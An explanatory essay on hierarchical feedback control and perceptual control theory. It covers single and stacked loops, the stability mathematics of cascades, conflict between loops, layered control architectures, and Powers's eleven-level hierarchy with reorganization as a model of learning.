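# Hierarchical control systems and how far they can go without planning

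## Feedback loops and the question of how far they reach

A feedback loop, which engineers also call a controller, senses some quantity, compares it with a target and acts to shrink the difference. In a hierarchical control system, these loops are arranged in levels, and the higher loops act by setting the targets of the lower ones. William T. Powers, a medical physicist, proposed in the middle of the twentieth century that people and animals are built this way throughout. A single loop can work without forecasts or plans, but it is an open question how much a system made only of such loops could do.

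### A thermostat and a cruise control

A room thermostat switches the heating on when the temperature falls to 20 degrees and off when it reaches 21. The signal from its temperature sensor is the loop's *perception*, a term for the signal inside a controller that represents the quantity it senses. The term doesn't imply awareness. The *reference* is the value at which the controller acts to keep its perception, here the narrow band between 20 and 21. The *error* is the reference minus the perception. A *disturbance* is any outside influence that would change the temperature if the heating did nothing, such as sunshine through the window, an open door or a frost.

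The heating has only two settings. The cruise control of a car has a continuous range, and in its simplest form it follows one line of arithmetic:

throttle = gain × (reference − perception)

*Gain* is how strongly a controller acts for each unit of error. Suppose the cruise control opens the throttle by 10 percentage points for every km/h of error, and the car meets a hill that needs 20 points more throttle than the flat road did. The car slows by 2 km/h, which adds enough error to open the throttle the extra 20 points. With double the gain, it slows by only 1 km/h. *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) describes the general case, in which a loop that meets resistance from the environment settles with an error just large enough to keep its output working against that resistance. Many cruise controls remove this remaining error by adding a term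 that grows for as long as an error lasts. Raising the gain has a limit, because engines respond late and a strong correction that arrives late overshoots.

The loop holds its perception steady, and that perception may not match the state of the world. Richard Kennaway, who wrote the mathematical appendix to one of Powers's later books, set his readers a puzzle about this in 2009. Someone places a candle near the thermostat, so that the sensor is always 5 degrees warmer than the room. The sensor still reads 20 to 21 degrees, but the room cools to between 15 and 16. In another of his puzzles, a faulty cruise control stays engaged while the driver presses gently on the brake. The brake acts on the loop as a disturbance, as a hill would, so the accelerator goes down and the speed hardly changes.

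The thermostat senses only temperature and the cruise control only speed, so neither detects the sunshine, hills or wind whose effects it counteracts. Neither device predicts anything, so the cruise control opens the throttle only once the car is on the hill. Nor does either device learn. A thermostat that has warmed the same cold room a thousand times applies the same rule the next time. The devices also don't plan, in the sense of comparing several things they might do. Neither registers that it is failing, as when a car speeds up on a steep descent even though the cruise control has closed the throttle completely.

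Engineers can build controllers that do some of these things. In a chemical plant, for example, a controller may measure the material flowing in and act before the process has drifted. Kennaway's point was that the task of control does not in general require it. (Some of his readers objected that even a thermostat must contain a model of its room in some sense, a dispute that turns largely on what counts as a model.)

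### Loops that set the targets of other loops

A thermostat's owner sets its reference by turning a dial, but in a *stack*, another loop sets the reference. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) of Powers's main work gives the example of a driver keeping a proper distance from the car in front. The loop for distance sets the reference for a loop for speed beneath it.

The distance loop has a reference of, say, 50 metres. Its output is a speed, which serves as the reference for the speed loop. This speed is 100 km/h when the gap is right, and 1 km/h less for every metre the gap is too short. The speed loop's output moves the accelerator. When the car in front slows down and the gap shrinks to 45 metres, the distance loop lowers the speed reference to 95 km/h. The speed loop still measures 100, so it has an error of minus 5 and eases off the accelerator. If the car in front stays at 95, the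 driver also settles at 95, 45 metres behind it, with the same kind of leftover error as the cruise control on its hill.

When the road climbs, the speed loop opens the throttle further, and the distance loop needs no information about the hill. The stack can also extend above and below these two loops. Drivers leave a longer gap on ice, so something must be changing the reference for distance, and Slate Star Codex suggests a higher loop that controls the risk of an accident. Lower loops move the pedal by controlling the tension of muscles in the leg and foot.

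A chain of commands could run the same car differently. An upper level would prescribe a movement, such as pressing the pedal down three centimetres for four seconds, and the lower level would carry it out. The movement would give the right result only with the road, load and wind for which it was chosen. A reference instead specifies what the lower level should perceive and leaves the movement open. The speed loop may press the pedal hard, lightly or not at all to reach 95 km/h, depending on what else is acting on the car.

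The central idea of the 1960 paper by Powers and colleagues was that the output of a higher system is "not a muscular force, but a goal" for the systems below. If the distance loop pushed on the accelerator directly, the speed would change, and the speed loop would register an error and push the accelerator back. Loops with their outputs tied together tend to work against and disable each other. A higher loop can steer a lower one without this conflict only by setting its reference. In their scheme, therefore, only the lowest loops interact directly with the outside world. The environment of every loop above them consists of signals from the next level down, and the loop changes that environment by changing what the level below is to perceive.

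### From cybernetics to perceptual control theory

Engineers worked out the classical theory of feedback in the 1930s and 1940s. Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) and W. Ross Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) applied it to living things, and the 1960 paper lists both books among the sources of its key ideas. Powers and R. K. Clark were physicists who came to psychology late, and they said the model had taken about six years. They published it with R. L. McFarland in two parts, from a veterans' hospital in Chicago. In the second part, Powers and colleagues acknowledged that treating a person as a "hierarchical array" of feedback systems departed from traditional psychology in important respects.

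They wrote that one could in principle build the bare stack to reproduce any human behaviour that did not involve adding new systems or changing the form of the existing ones. It would cope with many unfamiliar situations, but it would be helpless if the environment changed so that the same action began to have a different kind of effect. In the driver's case, it could handle a gust of wind or a heavy trailer, but not an accelerator that suddenly worked backwards.

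A separate system handles learning. It has a small set of inborn references for the state of the body, and when the body departs from them, it rewires the control hierarchy more or less at random. The rewiring is faster when the error is larger, and it slows down once a new arrangement has reduced the error.

Powers and colleagues also proposed that each loop stores recordings of its own past perceptions, and that higher loops set references by reviving these recordings. They added a path called the imagination connection, which sends the revived signal back up to the higher loop as if the lower loop had already achieved it. The higher loop can then register a goal as achieved while the body stays still. The paper's examples of what this makes possible include remembering, dreaming, hallucinating, and planning an action without performing it. The founding statement of the theory therefore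 gave planning a place in the hierarchy by adding a part that a plain stack of loops lacks.

The 1960 paper set out a design but reported no experiment or working machine. It also had a serious gap, which its authors acknowledged. If they had to design a many-levelled system that was stable, without wild oscillation or internal conflict, they wrote, "we would give up right here". Instead, they assumed stability because human beings are normally stable. That is a reasonable way to begin a theory of people, but it does not show whether someone could build such a system and have it work.

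Powers developed the scheme, with levels running from muscle tension up to abstract principles, in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. The scheme became known as perceptual control theory (PCT). Its thesis, stated in the title, is that an organism acts to keep its perceptions at their reference values. The main rival was stimulus-response psychology, in which events outside the organism cause its behaviour. Richard Marken's foreword to Powers (1989), *Living Control Systems*, contrasts behaviour as "evoked motor output" with behaviour as "controlled perceptual input".

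A driver in a crosswind shows the difference. The driver cannot see the wind, but the angle of the steering wheel closely matches its force because the driver keeps the view of the lane where it should be. If the driver decides to change lanes, the hands move because the reference has changed, even though the view has not. Lindsay (1974), reviewing Powers's book for *Science*, agreed that the model differed in kind from stimulus-response models but thought Powers exaggerated how universal those were. PCT never became mainstream, but a small group of researchers carried it on.

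### Kennaway's question

Kennaway came across Powers's book in the mid-1990s and used its principles to make a simulated walking robot. In 2009 he introduced control theory to readers of LessWrong, an online forum about human rationality, in *What is control theory, and why do you need to know about it?* The post ends with a list of topics he had not yet discussed, including the arrangement of control systems in hierarchies. In the last item, he observes that simple control systems succeed at their limited tasks while being "arational", and asks, "How much more is possible for arational systems built of control systems?"

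The question was awkward for that audience because many of them regarded Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a belief given new evidence, as the core of all effective thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for a view of this kind in *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008). If a mind starts with no information about some part of the world and later has ten bits of it, it must have met evidence in between and processed at least some of that evidence in roughly the direction that Bayes' theorem prescribes. Otherwise it would have created information from nothing, which Yudkowsky compared to breaking the second law of thermodynamics. He concluded that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something at least vaguely Bayesian.

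Kennaway took the forum's position to be broader, that all successful *action* rests on such reasoning, and he asked his readers to explain either the thermostat in those terms or why nobody could. The thermostat is a counterexample only to this broader position, because Yudkowsky's argument is about how a mind comes to have true beliefs. A thermostat warms a room and has nothing like a belief except its temperature reading.

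Several readers answered that the evidence was used earlier, by the thermostat's designer, who knew that heating warms a room, and that the device merely applies the designer's conclusion. One reader, who helped to teach sailing, made the same point about people. Beginners steer too timidly, or overshoot and overcorrect, until they have seen enough of how the boat responds to the tiller. Kennaway replied that the designer's reasoning explains how the thermostat came to exist, but that once installed, it works only by what is inside it. He compared this to evolution, which works differently from the animals it produces.

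It seems right to keep the two apart, but the readers' answer still applies. If a stack weighs no evidence itself, whatever fits it to its surroundings has to come from a designer, evolution or training, and the stack's reach depends on how much they can build into it.

An *arational* system succeeds without itself weighing evidence, predicting or planning, whereas an irrational system weighs evidence badly. A *reactive* system chooses each action from its present perceptions and at most a little stored state. The thermostat needs a little stored state because at 20.5 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature touched last. *Planning* means predicting the outcomes of alternative courses of action and choosing among them before acting, and a *deliberative agent* chooses its actions this way. Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents and Multi Agent Systems*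 (2024) reproduces a diagram of such an agent from the standard textbook of artificial intelligence, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The diagram has a box for what the world will be like "if I do action A" between the agent's picture of the present and its choice of action, where a thermostat has nothing.

Some machines fall between these categories. For example, some controllers estimate a car's speed by combining noisy readings with a running prediction, then apply a fixed rule to the estimate. They are not arational, because they weigh evidence and predict, but they never compare courses of action. A hierarchy can also include planning. The car that won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles run by the American defence research agency DARPA, had layers that planned its mission and motion above the layers that worked the controls. Kennaway's question is about hierarchies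 in which no level plans.

How far a stack of feedback loops can go without planning involves two questions. The first is which tasks such a stack can do at all. A single working machine is enough to show that a task is possible. The failure of one design shows little, since a better one might succeed, so ruling a task out for every possible stack takes a proof. The second question is which tasks a stack can do as well as a planner, and answering it requires comparing the two on the same task with an agreed measure of success.

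The answers can differ even for a thermostat. Say a room has heating but no cooling, its reference temperature is 20 degrees, and guests at a party will soon warm it by 4 degrees for an hour. Each hour's penalty is the square of the room's distance from 20 degrees, so large errors count heavily. The thermostat keeps the room at 20 until the guests arrive and then sits idle at 24, for a total penalty of 0 + 16 = 16. A planner that expected the party could let the room cool to 19 in the hour before, so that it reached only 23 during the party, for a total of 1 + 9 = 10. The thermostat works well on most days, but here the planner does better because it can accept a small error now to avoid a larger one later.

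## The mathematics of stacked feedback loops

The thermostat in that example acted only on errors that were already present. Two short equations determine how large such errors grow and how quickly a loop removes them, and the same algebra applies to stacked loops. The results are exact for the equations, but friction, delays and limited strength restrict how closely a real machine matches them.

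### One loop

Let p be the perception, r the reference and o the output. The first equation below describes a controller with gain c, and the second describes its environment:

o = c(r − p)

dp/dt = k·o + d

Here dp/dt is the rate at which p changes, k is how strongly the output moves it, and d is the disturbance. In the cruise control, p is the speed, o is the throttle and d is the slowing effect of a hill. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

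dp/dt = kc(r − p) + d

If r and d are constant, p settles where the right-hand side is zero, at p = r + d/(kc), which leaves an offset of d/(kc). The remaining distance to that value falls to 37 per cent of itself in every interval of 1/(kc), the loop's *time constant*. With kc = 10 per second and a disturbance of 1 unit per second, the offset is 0.1 units and the time constant is 0.1 seconds. Doubling the gain halves both. The offset formula also gives the 2 km/h that the cruise control lost on the hill.

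A moving reference also leaves an error. If r rises by 1 unit per second and there is no disturbance, the perception rises just as fast but stays 0.1 units behind.

The term that many cruise controls add to remove the steady offset is an *integral* term, a multiple of the running total of past error:

o = c(r − p) + g × (total of r − p over time)

The loop can settle only when the error is zero, because until then the running total of the error keeps changing. Once the loop settles, the total exactly cancels the disturbance, which is why some theorists read it as a model of the disturbance. With kc = 10 and kg = 25, a sudden disturbance of 1 pushes the perception at most 0.07 units from its reference value, and the error then fades to zero. With the same kc, a kg above 25 makes the loop overshoot as it returns. The error disappears completely only if the disturbance is steady. A disturbance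 that grows at a constant rate leaves a constant error.

In *Control of a multi-legged robot based on hierarchical PCT*, Kennaway (1999) gave the simulated robot's loops a leaking version of this total, in which each error counts for less over time. A leaking total can stop growing while some error remains, so it reduces the offset without removing it. Kennaway left even this term off by default.

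### A second level

Now let the loop control a speed p, and write a for kc, so that dp/dt = a(r − p). Above it, a second loop controls a position q, which changes at the rate dq/dt = p. The upper loop has its own reference R and gain C, and its output is the lower loop's reference:

r = C(R − q)

Since p is the rate of change of q, dp/dt is the acceleration, q″. Substituting everything into the lower loop's equation gives

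q″ + a·q′ + aC·q = aC·R

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The spring pulls towards R with strength aC, and the friction has strength a. Trying a solution that grows or decays as e^(st) leads to s² + as + aC = 0, whose solutions are

s = (−a ± √(a² − 4aC)) / 2

As long as C is at most a/4, the square root is real, and a position that starts at rest approaches R without overshooting. With a larger C, the position first overshoots R by about 4 per cent of its starting distance from R if C = a/2, 16 per cent if C = a, and 44 per cent if C = 4a.

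The driver following another car has a stack of this form, with C at 1 km/h per metre, or about 0.28 per second. To close a gap without overshoot, the driver needs a speed loop with an a of at least 1.1 per second, or a time constant of at most 0.9 seconds. If the car is heavy and the time constant is 3.6 seconds, a equals C, and a driver who starts 10 metres too far back will come 1.6 metres too close before settling.

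A single proportional loop does much worse at this task. If it turns the error in position directly into acceleration, the equation is

q″ = kc(R − q)

which describes a spring with no friction at all. The position swings back and forth around R without end, and more gain only makes it swing faster. The lower loop in the stack supplies the missing friction, because it opposes any speed that differs from its reference. Two simple loops can therefore bring the position to rest where one cannot.

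Verduzco-Flores and O'Reilly (2014), in *The cerebellum could solve the motor error problem through error increase prediction*, used this arrangement in a simulated arm with 11 muscles. The upper loops compared each muscle's length with a target and set target velocities for the lower loops. They report that such a two-level system stabilizes oscillations "with far more success than pure proportional control".

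The improvement comes from the second perception, and layering is only one way to use it. Combining the two loops gives a single formula for the output, cC(R − q) − cp. One controller with sensors for both position and speed could apply this formula directly and move the car in exactly the same way.

Layering makes the system easier to design. If a is much larger than C, the speed follows its reference so closely that the upper loop's equation reduces to dq/dt = C(R − q), the equation of one simple loop. The designer of the upper loop can then ignore the weight of the car and the slope of the road. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) call this effect *virtualization* in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*. In robotics, they note, path-planning software often treats four-legged robots, drones and wheeled machines alike as a simple vehicle that rolls forward and turns. The feedback loops underneath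 make that nearly true, unless the path demands more than those loops can follow.

### Why higher levels are usually slower

A motor-driven valve that fills a tank can have three levels of control. The lowest loop controls the motor's speed p, the next controls the valve's opening q, and the third controls the water level z. If q counts from the opening at which inflow equals outflow, then in suitable units dz/dt = q. The third loop sets the reference for the valve to K(R − z), where R is now the desired water level. The same substitutions as before give

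z‴ + a·z″ + aC·z′ + aCK·z = aC·K·R

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard stability test for equations of this kind, requires the product of the two middle coefficients to exceed the last one. Here that means a × aC > aCK, or K < a. The middle loop's gain C cancels out, so tuning the middle loop cannot stabilize the system if the top loop's gain exceeds the bottom loop's. With a = 10, C = 2.5 and K = 10, the water rises and falls every 1.3 seconds indefinitely, and with a larger K the swings grow over time.

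In these idealized equations, two levels can overshoot but always settle, whereas three levels may not settle. A stricter requirement is that the water reach its level without overshooting, for which K must be at most about 0.74. At that limit, the three gains are 10, 2.5 and 0.74 per second, so each higher level is between three and four times slower than the one below.

Signal delays tighten the limits further and can make even a single loop unstable. Suppose a loop with gain a receives its perception T seconds late. It keeps pushing for T seconds after the perception reaches the reference, then overcorrects in the other direction. The swings grow if a × T exceeds π/2 (about 1.57) and disappear only if a × T is at most 1/e (about 0.37). Verduzco-Flores and O'Reilly assumed a delay of 25 milliseconds for signals from the muscles and 150 for vision. In the idealized single loop, those delays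 would allow gains of up to about 15 and 2.5 per second without swinging.

Higher loops tend to have longer delays. Their perceptions often combine signals from several lower loops, and their outputs have no effect until those loops respond.

Engineers call such a stack a cascade and have rules of thumb for how far apart the loops' speeds should be. *Five Rules*, a handout on an engineering school's website, recommends an inner loop that responds at least five times faster than the outer one, so that the two don't work against each other. APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control* accepts three times faster and says twice may work in some cases. The factor of four from the algebra lies in between. None of these figures is a sharp boundary, since a stack with C = a still works if a 16 per cent overshoot does no harm.

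The price is that slowness multiplies from level to level. If the bottom loop has a time constant of 0.1 seconds and each level is four times slower than the last, the fifth level takes about 26 seconds and the tenth about seven hours. (How far the levels in people actually slow down is a question for experiments.)

The delay matters most for disturbances that only the upper loop can sense. If the tank springs a leak, the two lower loops keep the valve where it was until the water level has dropped enough for the third loop to act. A meter at the leak would give earlier warning, but a designer would have to foresee the leak and install one.

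### Wiring many loops to many

So far each loop has had one loop above it and one below. In an animal or a robot, one upper loop usually works through many lower ones, and each lower loop takes its reference from several upper ones. Suppose a bulldozer has one fast loop that controls the speed of its left track, x, and another that controls the speed of its right track, y. The bulldozer's forward speed depends on the sum, S = x + y, and its rate of turn depends on the difference, D = x − y.

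One upper loop controls S and another controls D. The first changes both track speeds in the same direction, and the second raises one while lowering the other. If e(S) and e(D) are their errors, then

dx/dt = C(e(S) + e(D))

dy/dt = C(e(S) − e(D))

Adding the two lines gives dS/dt = 2C·e(S), and subtracting them gives dD/dt = 2C·e(D). Each upper loop therefore behaves like the single loop at the start, unaffected by the other. With references of 10 for the sum and 2 for the difference, the tracks settle at 6 and 4.

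The wiring doesn't have to be this exact. If the connection from the turning loop to the right track had only half its proper strength, the turning loop would still reach its reference, but more slowly. Because its effects on the two tracks would no longer balance, it would also disturb the forward-speed loop, but this disturbance would fade as the turn approached its reference. A connection with the wrong sign is more serious, because a turning loop that raised both track speeds equally would have no effect on the turn.

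Kennaway's simulated robot, which has six legs and 18 joints, uses this tolerance. At the lower level, each joint has a loop that controls how fast its angle changes. Six upper loops control the body's height, forward position, sideways position, heading, pitch and roll. Their outputs set the 18 joint references through a fixed table of 1s, 0s and −1s. For instance, when the body is too low, the height loop swings all six shoulders down and opens all six elbows.

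A front elbow takes its reference from five upper loops at once, so any correction by one of them disturbs the others. Each upper loop resists these disturbances as it would resist a push from outside, and Kennaway reports that all six controlled their perceptions successfully. The robot's controller never calculated which joint angles would produce a given posture. However, Kennaway found the gains by guesswork and trial and error, and his demonstration on one simulated body shows only that crude wiring can be enough, not how often it is.

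A set of n lower variables can meet at most n independent targets. The references for S and D already fix both track speeds. Suppose we add a third loop, with the same gain as the other two, to hold the left track at 7, perhaps to reduce vibration. A sum of 10 and a difference of 2 require that track to run at 6, so no pair of speeds satisfies all three loops. The tracks settle at 6.33 and 4, and all three loops miss their references. Kennaway's robot stays within the limit, because a rigid body can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, which allows exactly six targets.

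### Conflict

The third loop on the bulldozer creates a mild case of *conflict*, in which two loops push the same variable toward different references. Matni and colleagues prove a general bound on the resulting error for two layers, each with its own list of targets. If the lists concern independent combinations of the underlying variables, both layers can meet every target exactly. If a combination appears on both lists with different targets, the larger of the two layers' errors can be reduced to half the difference between the targets, but no further.

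Real loops can do worse than the best compromise because their output is limited. Suppose two loops act on the same variable, both with a gain of 10 and a maximum output of 20 in either direction. One has a reference of 0 and the other a reference of 10. The table shows their outputs at different values of the variable.

| Variable | Output of the loop with reference 0 | Output of the loop with reference 10 | Net output |
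|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +20 | +10 |
| 2 | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| 5 | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| 8 | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| 9 | −20 | +10 | −10 |

Between 2 and 8 is a dead zone where both loops push with maximum force and cancel each other, so the variable drifts with any disturbance. A steady push of 5 carries it up to 8.5 or down to 1.5, depending on the push's direction. Either loop alone would have held the variable within 0.5 of its reference.

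In his 1973 book, Powers wrote that such a pair acts like a single system with a "virtual reference level" between the two real ones and a large dead zone around it. He thought people in conflict often behave this way. For example, someone who means to be both agreeable and assertive ends up being neither until circumstances push hard in one direction.

Higher gain widens the dead zone. With a gain of 20, the loops reach full output at smaller errors, and the zone runs from 1 to 9. Integral terms widen it further, until it fills the whole range between the references, because their output grows for as long as any error lasts. Raising the maximum output does help. With a maximum of 60 and the original gain of 10, the variable would settle firmly at 5, though only because each loop was constantly pushing against the other with a force of 50. Moving the references closer together also works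 and takes less force. With references of 0 and 3, the original loops would settle at 1.5 without reaching their limits.

In a stack, that remedy has to come from above, from whichever loop sets the references. Nothing in either of the lower loops registers that another loop is the source of its trouble, because to each of them the other is just a large disturbance. (A similar cancellation can leave a robot stuck behind an obstacle, pulled forward by its goal and pushed back by the wall.)

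### Why speed and flexibility are split between layers

The algebra explains why an upper loop has to be slow, but not why the most flexible part of a control system is so often at the top. John Doyle, a control theorist at the California Institute of Technology, has studied this question with several co-authors under the name *layered control architectures*.

Matni and colleagues begin with aircraft and spacecraft control, using a diagram from the Apollo missions. A guidance layer works out a path, and a control layer below it applies forces to keep the craft on that path. The control layer must respond so fast that it can use only a simple, fixed rule. The guidance layer handles a much larger problem over a longer stretch of time, so it issues instructions less often. Matni and colleagues derive such a design by starting with one large problem that covers everything the system must do.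 They give each layer its own copy of the variables it shares with its neighbours, then stop requiring the copies to agree exactly. Each layer can then solve a smaller problem, while the feedback loops keep the disagreement small.

There is also a reason in the hardware, which Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, worked out for the nervous system. A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick fibres, which carry signals quickly, or many thin ones, which carry more detail but more slowly. In their model, a disturbance of size at most 1 strikes at every time step. The controller's correction takes effect T steps after the disturbance and carries b bits of information, so it can take one of 2^b values. In the worst case, the error is then at least

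max(0, T) + 1/(2^b − 1)

The first term is the error that builds up during the T steps before any correction arrives. The second arises because there are only 2^b corrections to choose from. Suppose there is no delay and the error never exceeds M. The next disturbance can raise it to M + 1, and the best correction reduces that to (M + 1)/2^b. The error stays within its limit if (M + 1)/2^b = M, which gives M = 1/(2^b − 1).

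If the controller has warning of a disturbance, T becomes smaller, and with enough warning the first term vanishes. This is why two different layers can do better than two identical ones. For example, a mountain biker's nerves might gain one bit of detail for every time step of delay. Bumps come without warning, so the best nerve for them has one step of delay and one bit, with an error of 1 + 1 = 2. Bends in the trail are visible well in advance, so a nerve with five steps and five bits handles them with an error of 1/31, or about 0.03. The total error is 2.03, compared with 2.67 for the best pair of identical nerves, which have two steps and two bits each.

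The human eye fits this pattern. The reflex that steadies it when the head moves uses relatively few thick fibres and responds in about 10 milliseconds, while visual tracking uses about a million thin fibres and takes about 100 milliseconds. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) extends the idea to the immune system, where a fast, general response works alongside a slower, more specific one.

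Nakahira and colleagues also tested the model with a driving game in which people steered along a trail with bumps, bends, or both. The model predicts that the error with both should equal the sum of the errors from each alone. The error with both had a correlation of 0.57 with that sum, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two. This supports the prediction only moderately, because the correlation leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained and failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. In a second experiment, which added delays and made the steering coarser, the errors again combined roughly as predicted, but the averages came from four people.

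Delay increases the worst-case error more when errors grow by themselves, as they do on a bicycle that has begun to fall. Matni and colleagues extend the formula to this case. If the error multiplies by 1.5 at every step, a delay of three steps adds 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 = 4.75 to the worst-case error, compared with 3 when errors don't grow by themselves. If the error multiplies by 2^b or more at every step, no controller can keep it within bounds.

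These limits apply to both planners and simple loops because they depend only on when information arrives and how much of it there is. A planner that learns about a bump after hitting it is no better off than a reflex. Nakahira and colleagues call their upper layer a planning layer, but their mathematics requires only that it receive information about the bends early and respond accurately. A fixed rule that steers according to the visible trail would meet these requirements without comparing alternative routes.

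In the designs of Matni and colleagues, by contrast, the upper layers do plan. The top layer chooses where to go, and the middle layer typically computes a path by optimization or by searching among many candidates. Matni and colleagues present this as one design choice among several, so the theory gives a reason for slow, flexible upper layers but does not prove that they have to plan.

Some of the planning can also happen before the system runs. *A Three-Tier Time-Scale Architecture for Controlling Complex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) proposes an offline layer that computes for one to three years and stores many solutions. A layer in the running system uses these as starting points for its own optimization.

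The theory is least complete at the bottom of the stack. In a statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Doyle writes that the lowest loops often have delays and sparse connections, so each receives only part of the information and receives it late. Finding the best design under those conditions was for a long time "the most infamous intractable problem in control theory". He credits a newer method, system level synthesis, with offering a way to solve it. Kennaway dealt with the same difficulty by guessing the gains and adjusting them until the robot stood up.

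## Powers's hierarchy, from muscle tension to principles

Kennaway chose what each loop in his robot would sense. Powers studied people, whose loops, if they have them, are already in place. He spent decades trying to work out what the loops at each level perceive, and ended with a list of eleven kinds of perception. The upper levels matter most for how far a stack of loops can go, because the loops there are meant to do what most people would call thinking.

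### The eleven levels

In *Thread on levels of perception*, Powers (1992) explained to an email list of fellow researchers how he examined his own experience to decide whether one kind of perception belonged above another. A chair consists of legs, a seat and a back, but those are only smaller objects. It also consists of colours, shadings and edges, which are not objects, and nobody could see a chair without them. Objects therefore belong one level above colours and edges. The order also has to work for control. To make a drawn square slightly less square, a person must change its sides and corners, so the control loop for the shape has to act by setting references for the loops below.

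At the bottom of the list, an *intensity* signal measures how strongly one sensory nerve ending is stimulated, but not what kind of thing is stimulating it. People control only some of these signals, mainly those for muscle stretch and tension, which they feel as effort. Loops at this level drive the muscles directly. A *sensation* is probably a weighted sum of intensities. The taste of lemonade, for example, might be 0.6 times a sweetness signal plus 0.4 times a sourness signal. Loops for sensations set the references for muscle tension. *Configurations* are objects and static patterns, such as a face, a chord or the posture of an arm, and their loops set the references for sensations.

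A *transition* is a change from one configuration to another, with a path, a direction and a speed. A singer sliding up to a note controls a transition by steadily changing the reference for vocal cord position. An *event* is a stretch of change that a person perceives as one thing, such as a jump. The loop that controls an event sets references for the transitions within it. *Relationships* are perceptions such as "on", "inside" and "after". Someone leaning a bicycle against a wall controls a relationship between the two by setting references for events and the levels below them.

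Up to this point, perceptions vary smoothly. Powers called the next level, *category*, the first digital one, where different animals all count as dogs. Words belong to this level because a word is one perception that stands for a category of others. A *sequence* is an ordered set of steps, such as a recipe for French toast, and its loop calls for each step in turn. A *program* adds points of choice to the steps. A *principle*, such as caution, sets the references for which programs should be running, and a *system concept* sets the references for principles. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) gives physics as an example of a system concept, with the law of gravitation as one of its principles. Other examples are a government, a religion and the self.

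The list took a long time to reach this form. By a later count, the 1960 paper had five levels and the 1973 book had nine. The book's fifth level was sequence, followed by relationship, program, principle and system concept. Powers began to think of categories as a level shortly before he finished the book, but he added them only later. He also renamed the old sequence level "event". Then, prompted by questions from another member of the email list, he put a new sequence level between category and program, which brought the total to eleven.

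Powers concluded in 1995 that a perception can draw on any lower level, not only the next one down. For example, one taste can be saltier than another and one light brighter, so relationships can hold between sensations or even intensities.

### A glass of water

Suppose someone wakes up thirsty at night and goes to get a glass of water. For each level, the table gives one perception this person might be controlling.

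| Level | Perception under control |
|---|---|
| System concept | Being a good member of the household |
| Principle | Consideration for people who are asleep |
| Program | Getting a drink: use the tap if it runs, otherwise find a bottle |
| Sequence | Take a glass, fill it, drink |
| Category | Something that counts as a glass |
| Relationship | The glass under the tap |
| Event | Picking up the glass |
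| Transition | The hand moving towards the glass at a certain speed |
| Configuration | The fingers curved around the glass |
| Sensation | The pressure of the glass on the skin |
| Intensity | The tension of single muscles |

References travel down the hierarchy while perceptual signals travel up. Signals of tension and pressure combine to form the perception of a grip, which combines with the sight of the glass to form the perception of picking it up. When the glass is full, the loop for the sequence perceives that this step is complete and sends down references for the next.

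As the glass fills with water, it gets heavier and starts to pull the hand down. This stretches the arm muscles, and the loops that control stretch make them pull harder before the hand has dropped far. If a small error remains, the loop for the arm's posture corrects it by changing the references for the loops below, and nothing higher up has to change.

Powers described a driver in the same way. When a bump pushes the car to the left, the driver feels the sideways acceleration and immediately steers to the right. The car still turns a little, and slower visual loops correct the rest. A passenger who tugs gently at the steering wheel can feel the driver resist, even if the driver doesn't notice the tug.

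If the tap is dry, pulling harder with the arm won't help. The sequence stalls at its second step, and the program takes its other branch, getting a bottle from the fridge. If the fridge door squeaks loudly enough to wake the household, only the loop for consideration can detect the problem, and it may switch to a different program, such as waiting until morning. In each case, the lowest level that can both perceive the error and correct it does so.

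Powers also noticed that people seem able to keep only a few high-level tasks going at once, and that the others drift when their attention moves elsewhere. He thought a full model would need some way of switching among tasks, and he acknowledged that the existing one had none.

### Reorganization

No loop sets the references in the top row of the table, so they must come from somewhere else. Powers's explanation starts with *intrinsic variables*, such as body temperature and the bodily state people feel as hunger, whose references are in the genes. Inherited loops act on some of these variables directly, as when a cold person shivers. If an intrinsic error persists, the random rewiring Powers proposed in 1960, which he called *reorganization*, begins to alter the hierarchy itself. A person's highest references are therefore the result of heredity and of whatever reorganization has changed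 so far.

He later compared reorganization to how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. The bacterium cannot steer. It swims in a roughly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a new random direction. When the concentration of food is rising, it waits longer before tumbling, so it travels further toward food than away from it. In reorganization, a "direction" is a set of simultaneous changes to many connections in the nervous system. The connections keep changing in the same way while the intrinsic error shrinks, and a new random set of changes begins when the error grows.

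This search needs no information about what caused the error, but it can be very slow. For small changes, about half of all random directions reduce the error. With n connections, however, a typical random direction makes only about 1/√n as much progress as the best one, which is a tenth as much for a hundred connections and a hundredth for ten thousand. In a simulation Powers published in 2008, 14 loops controlling an arm's joint angles reorganized at the same time, and their control improved. A search across a whole brain would be far harder unless something first narrowed it to the connections that mattered.

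Reorganization preserves control loops rather than movements. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it with either paw or by backing into it. Powers, Abbott and colleagues argue that this variation is hard to explain if a reward strengthens the movement that came before it. In their account, the rat has acquired a loop that controls its access to food, and it varies its movements as needed.

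The process might also produce loops that act before an intrinsic error appears. Powers, Abbott and colleagues suggest how this could happen with shivering. Cold air blows on the skin a few seconds before the core of the body starts to cool. As long as the cooling recurs, random rewiring continues, until it connects the signal for cold skin to the input of the temperature loop. The loop then registers an error as soon as the air blows, so shivering starts early and the core stays warm. With no intrinsic error, rewiring stops and the new connection survives. If a tone regularly precedes the cold air, it can come to trigger shivering in the same way.

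The animal in this example prepares for the cold without forecasting anything. Similarly, a thermostat that reorganized could learn to lower the temperature before a party if parties were frequent and some signal reliably came before them. It still wouldn't lower the temperature ahead of a single unannounced party. The mechanism is a proposal by Powers, Abbott and colleagues, and it works only if the brain's anatomy allows the right connection to form.

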